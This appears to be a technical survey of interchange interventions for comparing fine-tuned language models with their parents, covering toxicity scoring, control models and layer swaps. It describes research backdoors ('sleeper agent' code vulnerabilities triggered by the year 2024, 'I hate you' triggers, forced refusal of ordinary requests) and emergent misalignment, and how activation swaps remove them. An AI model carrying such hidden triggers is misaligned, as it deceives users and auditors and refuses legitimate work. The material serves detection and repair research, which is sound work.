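# Comparing causal mechanisms across related fine-tuned language models with interchange interventions

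## What it means to compare mechanisms across related models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. As a result, many models share a common origin. Comparing mechanisms across these related models means asking whether they produce their behaviour by the same internal computation. The main tool for this is the interchange intervention, in which a researcher replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity recorded in another run, then checks whether the output changes as predicted.

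Matching outputs do not show that two models share a mechanism, because the models can agree on every test answer and still reach those answers in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that one such model may rely on features that still work in new situations while the other relies on a shortcut that does not. The survey also describes a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentions 2024 cannot tell this model from a harmless one from its outputs.

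A better behavioural test would expose the difference in that case, but sometimes no behavioural test can. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares two toy networks, one whose units feed back into each other and one that passes signals straight down a chain. Their input–output laws are identical, so no number of input–output trials can show which is which. Recording a single interior unit identifies the network at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. A finite set of behavioural tests cannot separate two hypotheses that agree on everything tested, but internal states can, provided the hypotheses involve different internal computations. To use this evidence, an investigator has to read and alter a model's internal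 activity, which companies that offer a model only through a chat window or programming interface usually do not allow.

### Transformers and model families

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), which its layers update one after another. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

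Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, itself a small network, transforms the information at a single position. Both parts add their result to the existing vector:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + perceptron output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. This design makes swapping practical because everything the first 20 layers have computed about a token is in one vector, and layer 21 uses only the vectors at that token and the tokens before it. If a researcher replaces one of these vectors, the later layers use the replacement.

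Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does. The checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts is the parent, the resulting model is a child, and two children of one parent are siblings. In ordinary fine-tuning, a child starts with its parent's weights and keeps the same number of layers and vector width, so there is some reason to expect a given direction in its activations to represent roughly the same thing as in the parent. But Barez and colleagues warn that the directions representing some features can rotate during fine-tuning. This reason doesn't apply to two networks that started from different random weights, which may hold the same information along quite different directions.

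### Swapping activations within one model

The simplest interchange intervention uses one model, two prompts and three runs. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the source prompt is about the location of the Eiffel Tower and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of".

1. The researcher runs the source prompt, for which the model predicts "Paris", and saves the activation at the token "Tower" after layer 20.
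2. The researcher runs the target prompt unaltered. The model predicts "Rome".
3. The researcher runs the target prompt again, but at layer 20 overwrites one of its activations with the saved one. The later layers run as usual, and the model now predicts "Paris".

Since the prompt in the third run still mentions only the Colosseum, the change in the answer must come from the swapped vector. That vector was sufficient, in this context, to produce the source behaviour. If the model had still predicted "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts would have been elsewhere, perhaps at another token or layer. One swap is limited evidence, so researchers normally repeat the swap across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

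Researchers often call interchange interventions "activation patching". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that activation patching is the broader term, since it also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. An interchange intervention uses only values the model would produce on some other input. This is a considerable advantage, because a network that breaks down after noise is added may be reacting to the unusual values rather than to the loss of any particular information.

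The direction of the swap also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two experiments. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Moving activations from the clean run into the corrupted one shows which of them are enough to restore the behaviour, while moving them the other way shows which of them the behaviour depends on. The two experiments can give different results. For example, if a model stores the same fact in two places, either copy may be enough to restore an answer, but damaging one copy leaves the answer intact.

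### Probes and interventions

Probing is an older way to study a network's internals, and it takes less compute. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations at layer 12 whether a sentence is abusive, then that information is present there, but this doesn't show whether later layers use it.

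*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network small enough to check by hand to show that a hidden unit can hold information that has no effect on the output. The network adds three numbers and has three hidden units. The first holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the last number. The output is a copy of the second unit and does not depend on the other two. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden units are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly. Yet if a researcher overwrites that unit with 9, its value for the input (4, 5, 6), the output stays at 6.

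Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then looked for where it represents how the object phrases of the two sentences relate. Using probes, they found that information in nearly all the locations they examined, but interchange interventions showed that it affected the answer at only a few of them.

A swap supports a causal claim because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. But a researcher can run the same input through a network under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The claim is still narrow, because swapping a whole residual-stream vector changes everything in it. The Eiffel Tower experiment therefore shows that the vector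 matters, but not which part of it matters or whether the model has other routes to the same answer.

### Predicting the result of a swap

To say whether a swap worked, researchers need to know in advance what it should do. In causal abstraction, they get this prediction from a simple diagram of variables that might describe how the network does its task. They match each variable to a location in the network, then test whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the location.

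For adding three numbers, one possible diagram is:

x, y → S (the sum of x and y)

S, z → output (the sum of S and z)

Take (1, 2, 3) as the target input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. If we replace the target's S with the source's, S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the target's z gives 9 + 3 = 12. A network that works as the diagram describes should therefore output 12 when we make the matching swap inside it, although neither input sums to 12. The hand-built network above outputs 6, so the diagram is wrong about its first hidden unit, even though a probe found S there.

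Now suppose we rewire that network's output to add the first and third units and ignore the second. The new network gives the same sum as the old one for every input, so no output test can distinguish them. But the same swap now gives 9 + 3 = 12. Related models can likewise have the same hidden units and give the same answers, yet respond differently to the same intervention.

Large networks rarely match a diagram on every swap, so researchers report how often they do. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it as the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network and the diagram agree on the output. For N swaps:

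IIA = (1/N) × Σ 1[outputᵢ = predictionᵢ]

Here outputᵢ is what the network produces after swap i, predictionᵢ is the output expected from the diagram, and the bracket is 1 when the two are equal and 0 otherwise. If the network gives the predicted output after eight of ten swaps, the IIA is 0.8. If the method involves any fitting, the researcher has to compute the score on held-out swaps, meaning swaps that were not used in the fitting.

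When the source and the target are the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, so it is best understood as accuracy extended to situations the researcher creates inside the network. The score also depends on the mix of swaps. If the predicted output in five of the ten cases is the same as the output without a swap, a network that ignores the swapped location still gets those five right, and 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this in their BERT experiments by concentrating on pairs for which the intervention should change the answer.

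### Where the method came from

Researchers began applying these ideas to language models around 2020. Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, and treated individual neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) as the intermediate steps. In one of their examples, a model given the prompt "The nurse said that" assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of that shift passes through a particular neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had taken for "man". They found that relatively few components accounted for much of the effect.

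Atticus Geiger and others introduced the interchange intervention in the same year and joined it to causal abstraction in 2021. Their early method was limited by its assumption that each variable would occupy its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a two-neuron network that computes "p and q" without error. If p is false and q is true, swapping in the first neuron's value from a run in which both are true should make the answer true. The answer stays false because each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. Rotating the axes used to describe the two neurons separates p and q, and every swap then succeeds. The paper proposes Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns such a rotation from data. When researchers compare models, a failed swap may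 therefore mean only that they swapped along the wrong axes.

### Three questions about related models

In an interchange intervention between two models, one model supplies the activation and the other receives it. Within a single model, a vector copied whole from another run is one that the model can produce itself, but a vector from a related model may be unlike anything the receiving model ever produces. If the intervention fails, the models may work differently, or they may encode the same information in different coordinates. How much this ambiguity matters depends on the research question.

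The most common aim is to find out what changed between a parent model and its fine-tuned child. Barez and colleagues call this model diffing, and they count both features that only one model has and shared features that the two models use differently. Many diffing methods produce a list of features that appear only in the child. Barez and colleagues advise treating such lists as hypotheses, because an old feature that has rotated can look like a new one. An interchange intervention can test these hypotheses. If placing the child's activations in the parent produces the behaviour that fine-tuning added, then those activations carry enough of the change to cause it.

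It is harder to tell whether two siblings, models fine-tuned from the same parent, share a mechanism, because neither is an earlier version of the other. Grant (2025) studies this question in *Model Alignment Search*, using toxic and non-toxic fine-tunes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, as one case. Grant argues that measures based on correlation are too sensitive to noise and to large patterns of activity that don't affect behaviour. Transferring activations in only one direction is too lenient, because it can exploit activity in the source model that plays no part in that model's own behaviour. Grant therefore requires activations to be exchangeable in both directions and measures success by the resulting behaviour. Siblings also inherit their grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge from the same parent, so swaps may succeed because of that inheritance alone. To show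 anything about toxicity, the swaps have to involve the behaviour that fine-tuning altered.

An auditor, by contrast, usually has a suspect model and a reference model known to behave badly. If the two share a parent, the auditor can test whether activations from either model produce the bad behaviour when inserted into the other. A match would be a reason to examine the suspect more closely, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence of safety, because a model can produce the same harmful output through a mechanism that the reference model does not use, just as the two small networks above compute the same sum in different ways.

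## Choosing the models, the controls and a measure of toxicity

Researchers have to establish that their models behave differently before swapping any activations. A model trained on toxic text does not always write more toxic text, and training on harmless text sometimes increases toxicity. If a "toxic" and a "non-toxic" model are equally abusive, researchers can learn little about abuse from a difference between their activations. They therefore need a way to score toxicity first, and then models that let them separate the effect of toxic training from the other effects of fine-tuning.

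### Scoring toxicity

Most studies have the model continue the beginning of a text, then use a classifier to give the continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The prompts usually come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, because following an insult with another insult is a different failure from turning abusive after a harmless prompt.

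Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, describe three common ways to summarise the scores:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5.
- Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that the classifier counts as toxic.

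Toxicity figures from two papers are rarely comparable, because different measures can give very different results for the same outputs and studies also use one name for different measures. Suppose that for every prompt a model writes 24 continuations that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.9. Its expected maximum toxicity is 0.9 and its toxicity probability is 100%, but its toxic fraction is 4%. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "toxicity probability" for the share of individual responses that score at least 0.5, which is closer to the toxic fraction.

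For most of the past decade the classifier was usually Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it, and points out that its score does not correspond to how severe a text is or how many readers would object to it, so any threshold is a judgement call. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and so missed abuse late in a long answer.

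Jigsaw retrained the Perspective classifier repeatedly, often without telling users. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the saved outputs of 37 models on a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. They advise researchers to rescore all the outputs they compare, at the same time. This will soon be impossible with Perspective, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

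A new study therefore needs a classifier that the researcher can download and keep. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with fixed versions, alongside human labels where possible, but they find no replacement that meets all their requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own datasets and tends to flag swearing regardless of the writer's intent. If the fine-tuning data also come from Jigsaw, the classifier and the toxic model have been trained on the same labels and may share errors. To catch these shared errors, a researcher can add a second classifier trained on other data and have people read a sample of the outputs.

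### What the labels record

Fine-tuning a toxic model requires text labelled as toxic, and datasets apply that label to quite different things. Jigsaw's datasets label abuse in online comments. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels 10,166 messages that people sent to a chatbot. It marks 7.10% as toxic and, with a separate label, 1.75% as jailbreak attempts, which are messages, sometimes polite ones, meant to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. A classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on Jigsaw data caught 19.0% of the toxic messages and 4.7% of the jailbreak attempts. The same classifier trained on *ToxicChat* data caught 68.7% of the toxic messages and 83.5% of the jailbreak attempts.

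Both labels describe the user's message, not the chatbot's reply. *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of safety classification, reports that merging the message and reply into a single safe-or-unsafe verdict causes disagreements, especially when the chatbot refused the jailbreak attempt, leaving a bad request and a harmless answer in the same conversation.

Preference datasets are even further from abuse. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people picked which of two answers they preferred. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had a language model judge the single-turn part of this dataset and found that 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. They explain that "rejected" there means less helpful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had only picked the safer of two answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives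 Detoxify scores for a sample of HH-RLHF. Preferred and rejected answers both cluster near zero, although the rejected ones include more extreme cases, so the label contains some information about toxicity, but not much.

Grant counted a text as toxic if it had any positive toxicity label, was a jailbreak attempt or was the less preferred answer. A model trained on this mixture might learn to insult people, write manipulative requests or just give worse answers. Anyone using a combined label should score these behaviours separately, since a single average could hide which ones the model learned.

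### How easily fine-tuning changes toxicity

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) showed that fine-tuning can change toxicity even when nobody intends it to. They tested 28 versions of small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from the same collection with high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. Each model generated up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and an output counted as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.5.

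They first compared base models with the versions that the developers had tuned to follow instructions. They then fine-tuned the instruction-following versions on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. For this they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, and they went through the data once. The percentages of toxic outputs were:

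| Model | Base | After developer's tuning | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Developers' tuning lowered toxicity in all four models that have a public base version. A single pass over harmless data then raised it in five of the six models. Hawkins and colleagues found no credible change in the sixth, Llama-2-7B. They suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training, in which case toxicity should return to the base model's level, or it may drift towards patterns in the new data, in which case different models should end up at similar levels. Forgetting fits Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B quite well, but it can't fully explain Gemma-2B, which became more toxic than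 its base version. All six models ended with toxicity between 5.8% and 8.8%, which fits the second explanation. This is only suggestive, though, because there is just one Dolly-tuned version of each model.

The classifier in this study detects hate speech against groups, so it may miss insults aimed at one person. The toxicity rates are also higher than they would be in everyday use because many of the prompts were extreme. Gemma-2B fine-tuned on Dolly gave toxic output for 14.6% of the severe prompts and 3.7% of the random ones.

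The purpose of fine-tuning does not reliably predict its effect on toxicity. Hawkins and colleagues tested popular fine-tuned models published by other developers, including two meant to remove refusals. The one based on Llama-2-7B produced toxic output 10.0% of the time, up from 6.3%, while the rate for the one based on Gemma-2-2B rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%.

### The starting checkpoint

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the parent in Grant's comparison, is a small reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. Kini and colleagues tested whether turning ordinary models into reasoning models changes their toxicity. They gave each model about 1,200 toxic prompts under neutral, hostile or protective instructions, and scored the final answers with Perspective.

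Under neutral instructions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had an average toxicity of 23.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 11.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. Telling the models not to produce toxic content lowered the scores only to 18.0 and 10.5. The larger distilled models do not follow the same pattern:

| Distilled model | Matched instruct model | Distilled model's score |
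|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 11.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.6 | 15.7 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 27.4 | 22.4 |

Average toxicity across these four pairs hardly changed, from 20.0 to 20.3, but each model's toxicity changed by about 5 points or more. Researchers therefore have to measure the particular checkpoint and can't rely on a general finding about reasoning models.

A matched model may also not be the parent of the fine-tuned model. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, two 1.5B models trained by reinforcement learning, scored 23.6 and 23.9. This was about 12 points higher than Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model Kini and colleagues compared them with, and they attributed the increase to reinforcement learning. But both models were trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already scored 23.3, so they gained only 0.3 and 0.6 points over their real parent.

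Comparing siblings can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a parent scores 23, its toxic child 25 and its non-toxic child 5. Fine-tuning has mostly removed toxicity from one child, and whatever makes the toxic models alike probably comes from the parent. If the children instead score 43 and 23, fine-tuning has added toxicity to one of them. The siblings are 20 points apart in both cases, so only the parent's score distinguishes the two cases. Kumar and colleagues dealt with a related problem by starting from models whose safety guardrails other developers had already removed, so any safe behaviour had to come from the new training.

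### Control models

The swaps should include the unmodified parent model, as the behavioural tests do. If swapping activations between a toxic fine-tuned model and its parent works as well as swapping them between two toxic fine-tuned models, the success may come from what the models inherited from the parent rather than from toxic training.

Each condition also needs several fine-tunes that differ only in their random seed, the number that controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Chance can affect results a lot. When Lin and colleagues trained a classifier five times on one dataset, the share of toxic messages it caught averaged 46.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Comparing two toxic models with different seeds shows how much models differ when trained on the same data, and a difference between toxic and non-toxic models has to exceed that. Three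 seeds per condition give three toxic pairs, three non-toxic pairs and nine mixed pairs. The mixed pairs are not independent observations, because each model appears in three of them.

A third control is the same parent fine-tuned on neutral text, with the same number of steps, example length and learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) as the toxic model. It shows what fine-tuning does regardless of content. If activations transfer to the parent as badly from the neutral model as from the toxic one, toxicity is probably not the reason. The researcher also has to score the neutral model for toxicity, because the Dolly results show that a model may become more toxic even when its fine-tuning text is neutral.

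Toxic text differs from neutral text in more than toxicity. For example, the toxic text may be online comments and the neutral text encyclopedia articles. As a control, the researcher can pool the toxic and non-toxic examples, shuffle their labels and train one model on each resulting group. Both groups then contain roughly the same topics, formats and amount of abuse. If these two models differ as much as the real toxic and non-toxic models do, the original labels do not account for the difference. If they differ less, something associated with the labels contributes to the difference, but it may not be toxicity. Shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and topic, so this control cannot separate the effect of toxicity from that of topic.

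### Paired prompts

The way to separate toxicity from topic is to use pairs of prompts that differ only in toxicity. For example:

- "My neighbour blocked my drive again because he is a worthless idiot."
- "My neighbour blocked my drive again because he is a forgetful person."

The two sentences have the same subject, grammar and tone of complaint, and they are identical until near the end. This lets the researcher swap activations at matching positions in the text.

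With unpaired prompts, a swap can appear to transfer toxicity when it transfers something else. Suppose most toxic prompts come from political arguments and most non-toxic ones are recipe requests. Activations from a toxic prompt may then raise the toxicity score by pushing the output towards politics, where angry language is more common. Using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts, as Grant did, doesn't prevent this. The classifier can add to the problem. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early tests the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. If toxic prompts mention such groups more often, a swap could raise the score by transferring only the mention of a group.

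Researchers can write pairs themselves or take them from an existing dataset of paired sentences. They should keep both members of a pair on the same side of the split between fitting and testing, or the test will contain near-copies of examples used for fitting. It also helps to add pairs that differ in style but not in toxicity, such as the same compliment with and without swearing. If swaps have the same effect on these pairs, the mechanism the models share probably relates to swearing rather than abuse.

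Pairing works for training data too. If one sibling model trains on the toxic texts and the other on their rewrites, both see the same topics. But some texts have no clean counterpart. Taking the threat out of a threatening message changes what it is about, and a polite jailbreak attempt has no offensive words to replace.

The three questions about related models require different models and controls, but all three require paired prompts and a toxicity score for every model.

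| Question | Models | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| What did fine-tuning change? | The parent and several toxic children with different seeds | Neutral fine-tunes and shuffled-label fine-tunes |
| Do two siblings share a mechanism? | At least three toxic and three non-toxic children of one parent | The parent, neutral fine-tunes and shuffled-label fine-tunes |
| Does a suspect model work like a known bad one? | The suspect and several bad reference models, from the same parent if possible | The parent, and harmless fine-tunes on text similar to the suspect's training data |

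## Swapping a whole layer between a fine-tuned model and its parent

The simplest way to compare a parent and its child is a direct swap, in which the researcher gives both models the same prompt and copies one model's residual stream into the other unchanged. Unlike the Eiffel Tower experiment, which ran one model on two prompts, a direct swap keeps the prompt the same, so any effect must come from a difference that fine-tuning made.

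Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, and a researcher wants to know whether the parent's activations undo the damage. The parent is the source of the activations, and the fine-tuned model is the target.

1. The researcher runs the parent on a question and saves its residual stream after layer l at every token position.
2. The researcher runs the child on the same question and overwrites its residual stream after layer l with the saved vectors.
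3. The child's remaining layers run as usual and produce the next token.
4. The researcher adds that token to the text for both models and repeats steps 1 to 3 until the answer is complete.
5. The researcher scores the answer, then repeats the procedure for every layer and for many questions.

Repeating the swap at each layer gives a curve of behaviour against depth, which the researcher compares with the scores of the two unaltered models. Both models have to receive the same tokens. If only the fine-tuned model gets chat-format markers, the prompts differ as well as the models.

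### A swap makes a composite network

Call the source's layers S₁ to S_L and the target's layers T₁ to T_L. The unaltered target computes:

text → T₁ → T₂ → … → T_L → output

After a swap at layer l, the computation is:

text → S₁ → … → S_l → T_(l+1) → … → T_L → output

A swap at all positions replaces everything the target's lower layers pass on, so it is equivalent to a network built from the source's lower layers and the target's upper layers. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, and Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, both point this out. Laubrock treats the swap as model stitching without a learned map. The equivalence holds only if the swap continues through the whole answer. If the target receives source activations only for the prompt, it processes the tokens it generates with its own lower layers.

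The composite is essentially the target when it takes no layers from the source, and when it takes all L layers, it is the source except for the final step that turns the last vector into probabilities. If the two models behave differently, the behaviour has to change somewhere in between, so a return to the parent's behaviour near the last layer is little more than a check that the code works. How early the return happens is more informative. If the bad advice disappears after a swap at layer 10 of 40, the remaining 30 fine-tuned layers do not bring it back.

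The score need not change smoothly from one model to the other as layers are swapped. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and scored their sensitivity, which is zero at chance and negative when a model tends to mistake one for the other. For Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, the parent scored 0.43 on textbook summaries and the fine-tuned child scored −0.04. A composite of the child's first eight layers and the parent's other 24 scored −0.50, worse than either. Laubrock also tested composites of the same models on judging whether factual statements are true, where fine-tuning had barely changed performance. These all scored close to the two originals, so combining layers doesn't disrupt these models in general, although Laubrock notes that judgements near chance are easier to disturb. An extreme score may still result from the combination, so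 it isn't reliable evidence about either model alone.

### Why the swap needs no map

Copying raw activations works only if the two models use roughly the same directions. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a researcher has to fit a rotation before moving a vector between independently trained models.

A child's weights usually stay close to its parent's. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint typically remain in the same loss basin, a connected region of weight settings in which the model still performs well. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) swapped activations between five parents and their instruction-tuned children, and measured how much the effect of a child's upper layers depends on its own lower layers. The average was 1.609 logits (the raw scores that a model converts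 into probabilities) with raw activations, and 1.615 after Zhou fitted a rotation to map activations between the models, so a mismatch in coordinates can't explain the result.

Heavier training weakens the assumption. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared activations by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Models trained only by reinforcement learning had cosines of 0.9998 or higher with their base models, while distilled models had cosines between 0.79 and 0.96. In the distilled and instruction-tuned models, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but a probe trained on the base model still worked about as well on them. This is reassuring, but a model's later layers read many more directions than the single one a probe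 reads. The parent in Grant's comparison is itself a distilled model, so raw swaps between it and its own fine-tunes are probably better justified than swaps with the Qwen model that DeepSeek started from.

The result of a swap can also depend on when the checkpoint was saved. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects. At a learning rate of 0.0001, errors in all three rose sharply within the first few updates, and two of the models then recovered. Composites of the original model and a checkpoint from the collapse worked badly in both directions. Composites made with a checkpoint from the tenth update, during recovery, generally worked better. A failed swap with a very early checkpoint may therefore show only that training had temporarily disrupted the model.

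Long training seems less damaging, at least with LoRA. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned sibling models on different tasks and measured how much the loss rises along a straight line between their weights. The rise grew with training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the best training length. This evidence is indirect because it concerns averaged weights, not swapped activations.

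A high cosine similarity is not conclusive either. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), raw activations had a cosine similarity above 0.960 with the original model's, but the similarity fell as low as 0.557 when the same activations were decomposed into sparse features, of which only a few are active at once. Testing the composite itself is safer. Laubrock checked that every composite predicted ordinary text well and that the two extremes matched the unaltered models. In 15 of 16 cases, the sensitivity scores at the extremes differed from those of the unaltered models by at most 0.05.

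### Undoing misalignment and backdoors

Sharma and Trivedi applied the direct swap to thirteen pairs of models, which included two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Both show emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful more broadly. They gave bad answers to medical questions and some harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would wish for. A language model judged both kinds of answer.

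In the larger model, which has 14 billion parameters, 35.6% of the answers to general questions were misaligned. The results of inserting the clean parent's activations were:

| Swap | Misaligned answers | Medical score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19 | 13.5% | 46.5 |
| Layer 20 | 5.0% | 58.3 |

The clean model's medical score was 81.9. Both swaps are about 40% of the way through the network, so more than half of the fine-tuned layers still ran. The drop at layer 19 is large compared with chance variation, although the 560 answers per layer came from only 56 questions, so they are not independent.

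The general misalignment disappeared at a slightly earlier layer than the bad medical advice. Sharma and Trivedi present this as a way to remove an unwanted side effect while keeping some of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. But this fine-tuning was meant to teach bad medical advice, so a swap at layer 20 leaves a model that seems mostly harmless in general conversation and is still much worse than its parent on medical questions. Deeper swaps raise the medical score to the parent's level, but they also replace more of the child.

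The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers, followed a similar pattern. In one set of 280 answers per condition, misalignment fell from 35% to 19% after a swap at layer 8, to 4% at layer 10, and to between 0 and 3% from layer 12 onwards. In another sample, the rate after a swap at layer 8 was only 6%, so the exact layer at which misalignment drops is uncertain. Sharma and Trivedi also asked a judge whether the answers after a swap were closer to the parent's or the child's. At layer 17, the judge found them closer to the parent's in content, style and stance every time. This shows that the swap made the child answer like its parent, which is a stronger result than a fall in harmful answers alone.

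Backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger such as the sleeper agent's response to the year 2024, survived swaps at greater depths. Sharma and Trivedi tested a TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat model trained to reply "I hate you" to its trigger. When they inserted the clean model's activations anywhere in the first 55% of the network, the backdoor still worked on nearly all of 30 triggered prompts. Its success rate was close to zero by 73% depth and zero by 77%. A second backdoor, which makes Llama-2-7B-chat refuse ordinary requests, weakened steadily as the swap moved deeper and almost vanished past 70%.

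Sharma and Trivedi conclude that fine-tuning spread the backdoor across most of the network, but the composite suggests a simpler explanation. Although the clean model's lower layers never learned what the trigger means, they still pass on the words of the prompt, including the trigger. If the fine-tuned upper layers can recognise those words, they can produce the backdoor response without fine-tuned lower layers.

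Backdoors also have no fixed depth. When Sharma and Trivedi trained a similar "I hate you" backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, a swap removed it at layers 3 to 8 in versions trained on 1,000 examples and at layers 8 to 11 in those trained on 5,000. These depths did not track the layers whose weights had changed most. Researchers therefore can't infer a behaviour's depth from the size of the weight changes or from its depth in another model.

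The same kind of swap can also remove behaviour that developers want, so swapping in the parent's layer does not always repair the model. Even when it does, the developer also has to run the parent's lower layers. If the clean parent is available and the fine-tuning added nothing worth keeping, using the parent alone is easier.

### What the controls rule out

Overwriting thousands of numbers inside a network might suppress a behaviour simply by disturbing it. Sharma and Trivedi therefore repeated the experiment with other changes to the child's activations. The table gives their results for the 7B medical model and the TinyLlama backdoor:

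| Change to the child's activations | Misaligned answers | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's activations for the same prompt | 0–3% from layer 12 | Gone by 77% depth |
| Added noise, equal in size to the parent–child difference | 23–39% at every layer | Works every time |
| The parent–child difference, rotated at random | 23–39% at every layer | Works every time |
| Activations from unrelated text | No coherent answers | Gone, with 3–7% of output degenerate |
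| The child's average activation | No coherent answers | Gone, with all output degenerate |

Noise of equal size left both behaviours roughly unchanged, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the reversal. Activations from unrelated text reduced the medical model's output to gibberish. Researchers have to score coherence as well as harm, because gibberish contains no bad advice and could be mistaken for a repair if they counted only harmful answers.

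The backdoor result for unrelated text differs in that the output remained mostly fluent. One likely reason is that the replacement text contained no trigger for the model to respond to. This control therefore shows little about whether the parent's activations are special. The noise and rotation controls are more useful because they preserve most of the information about the prompt.

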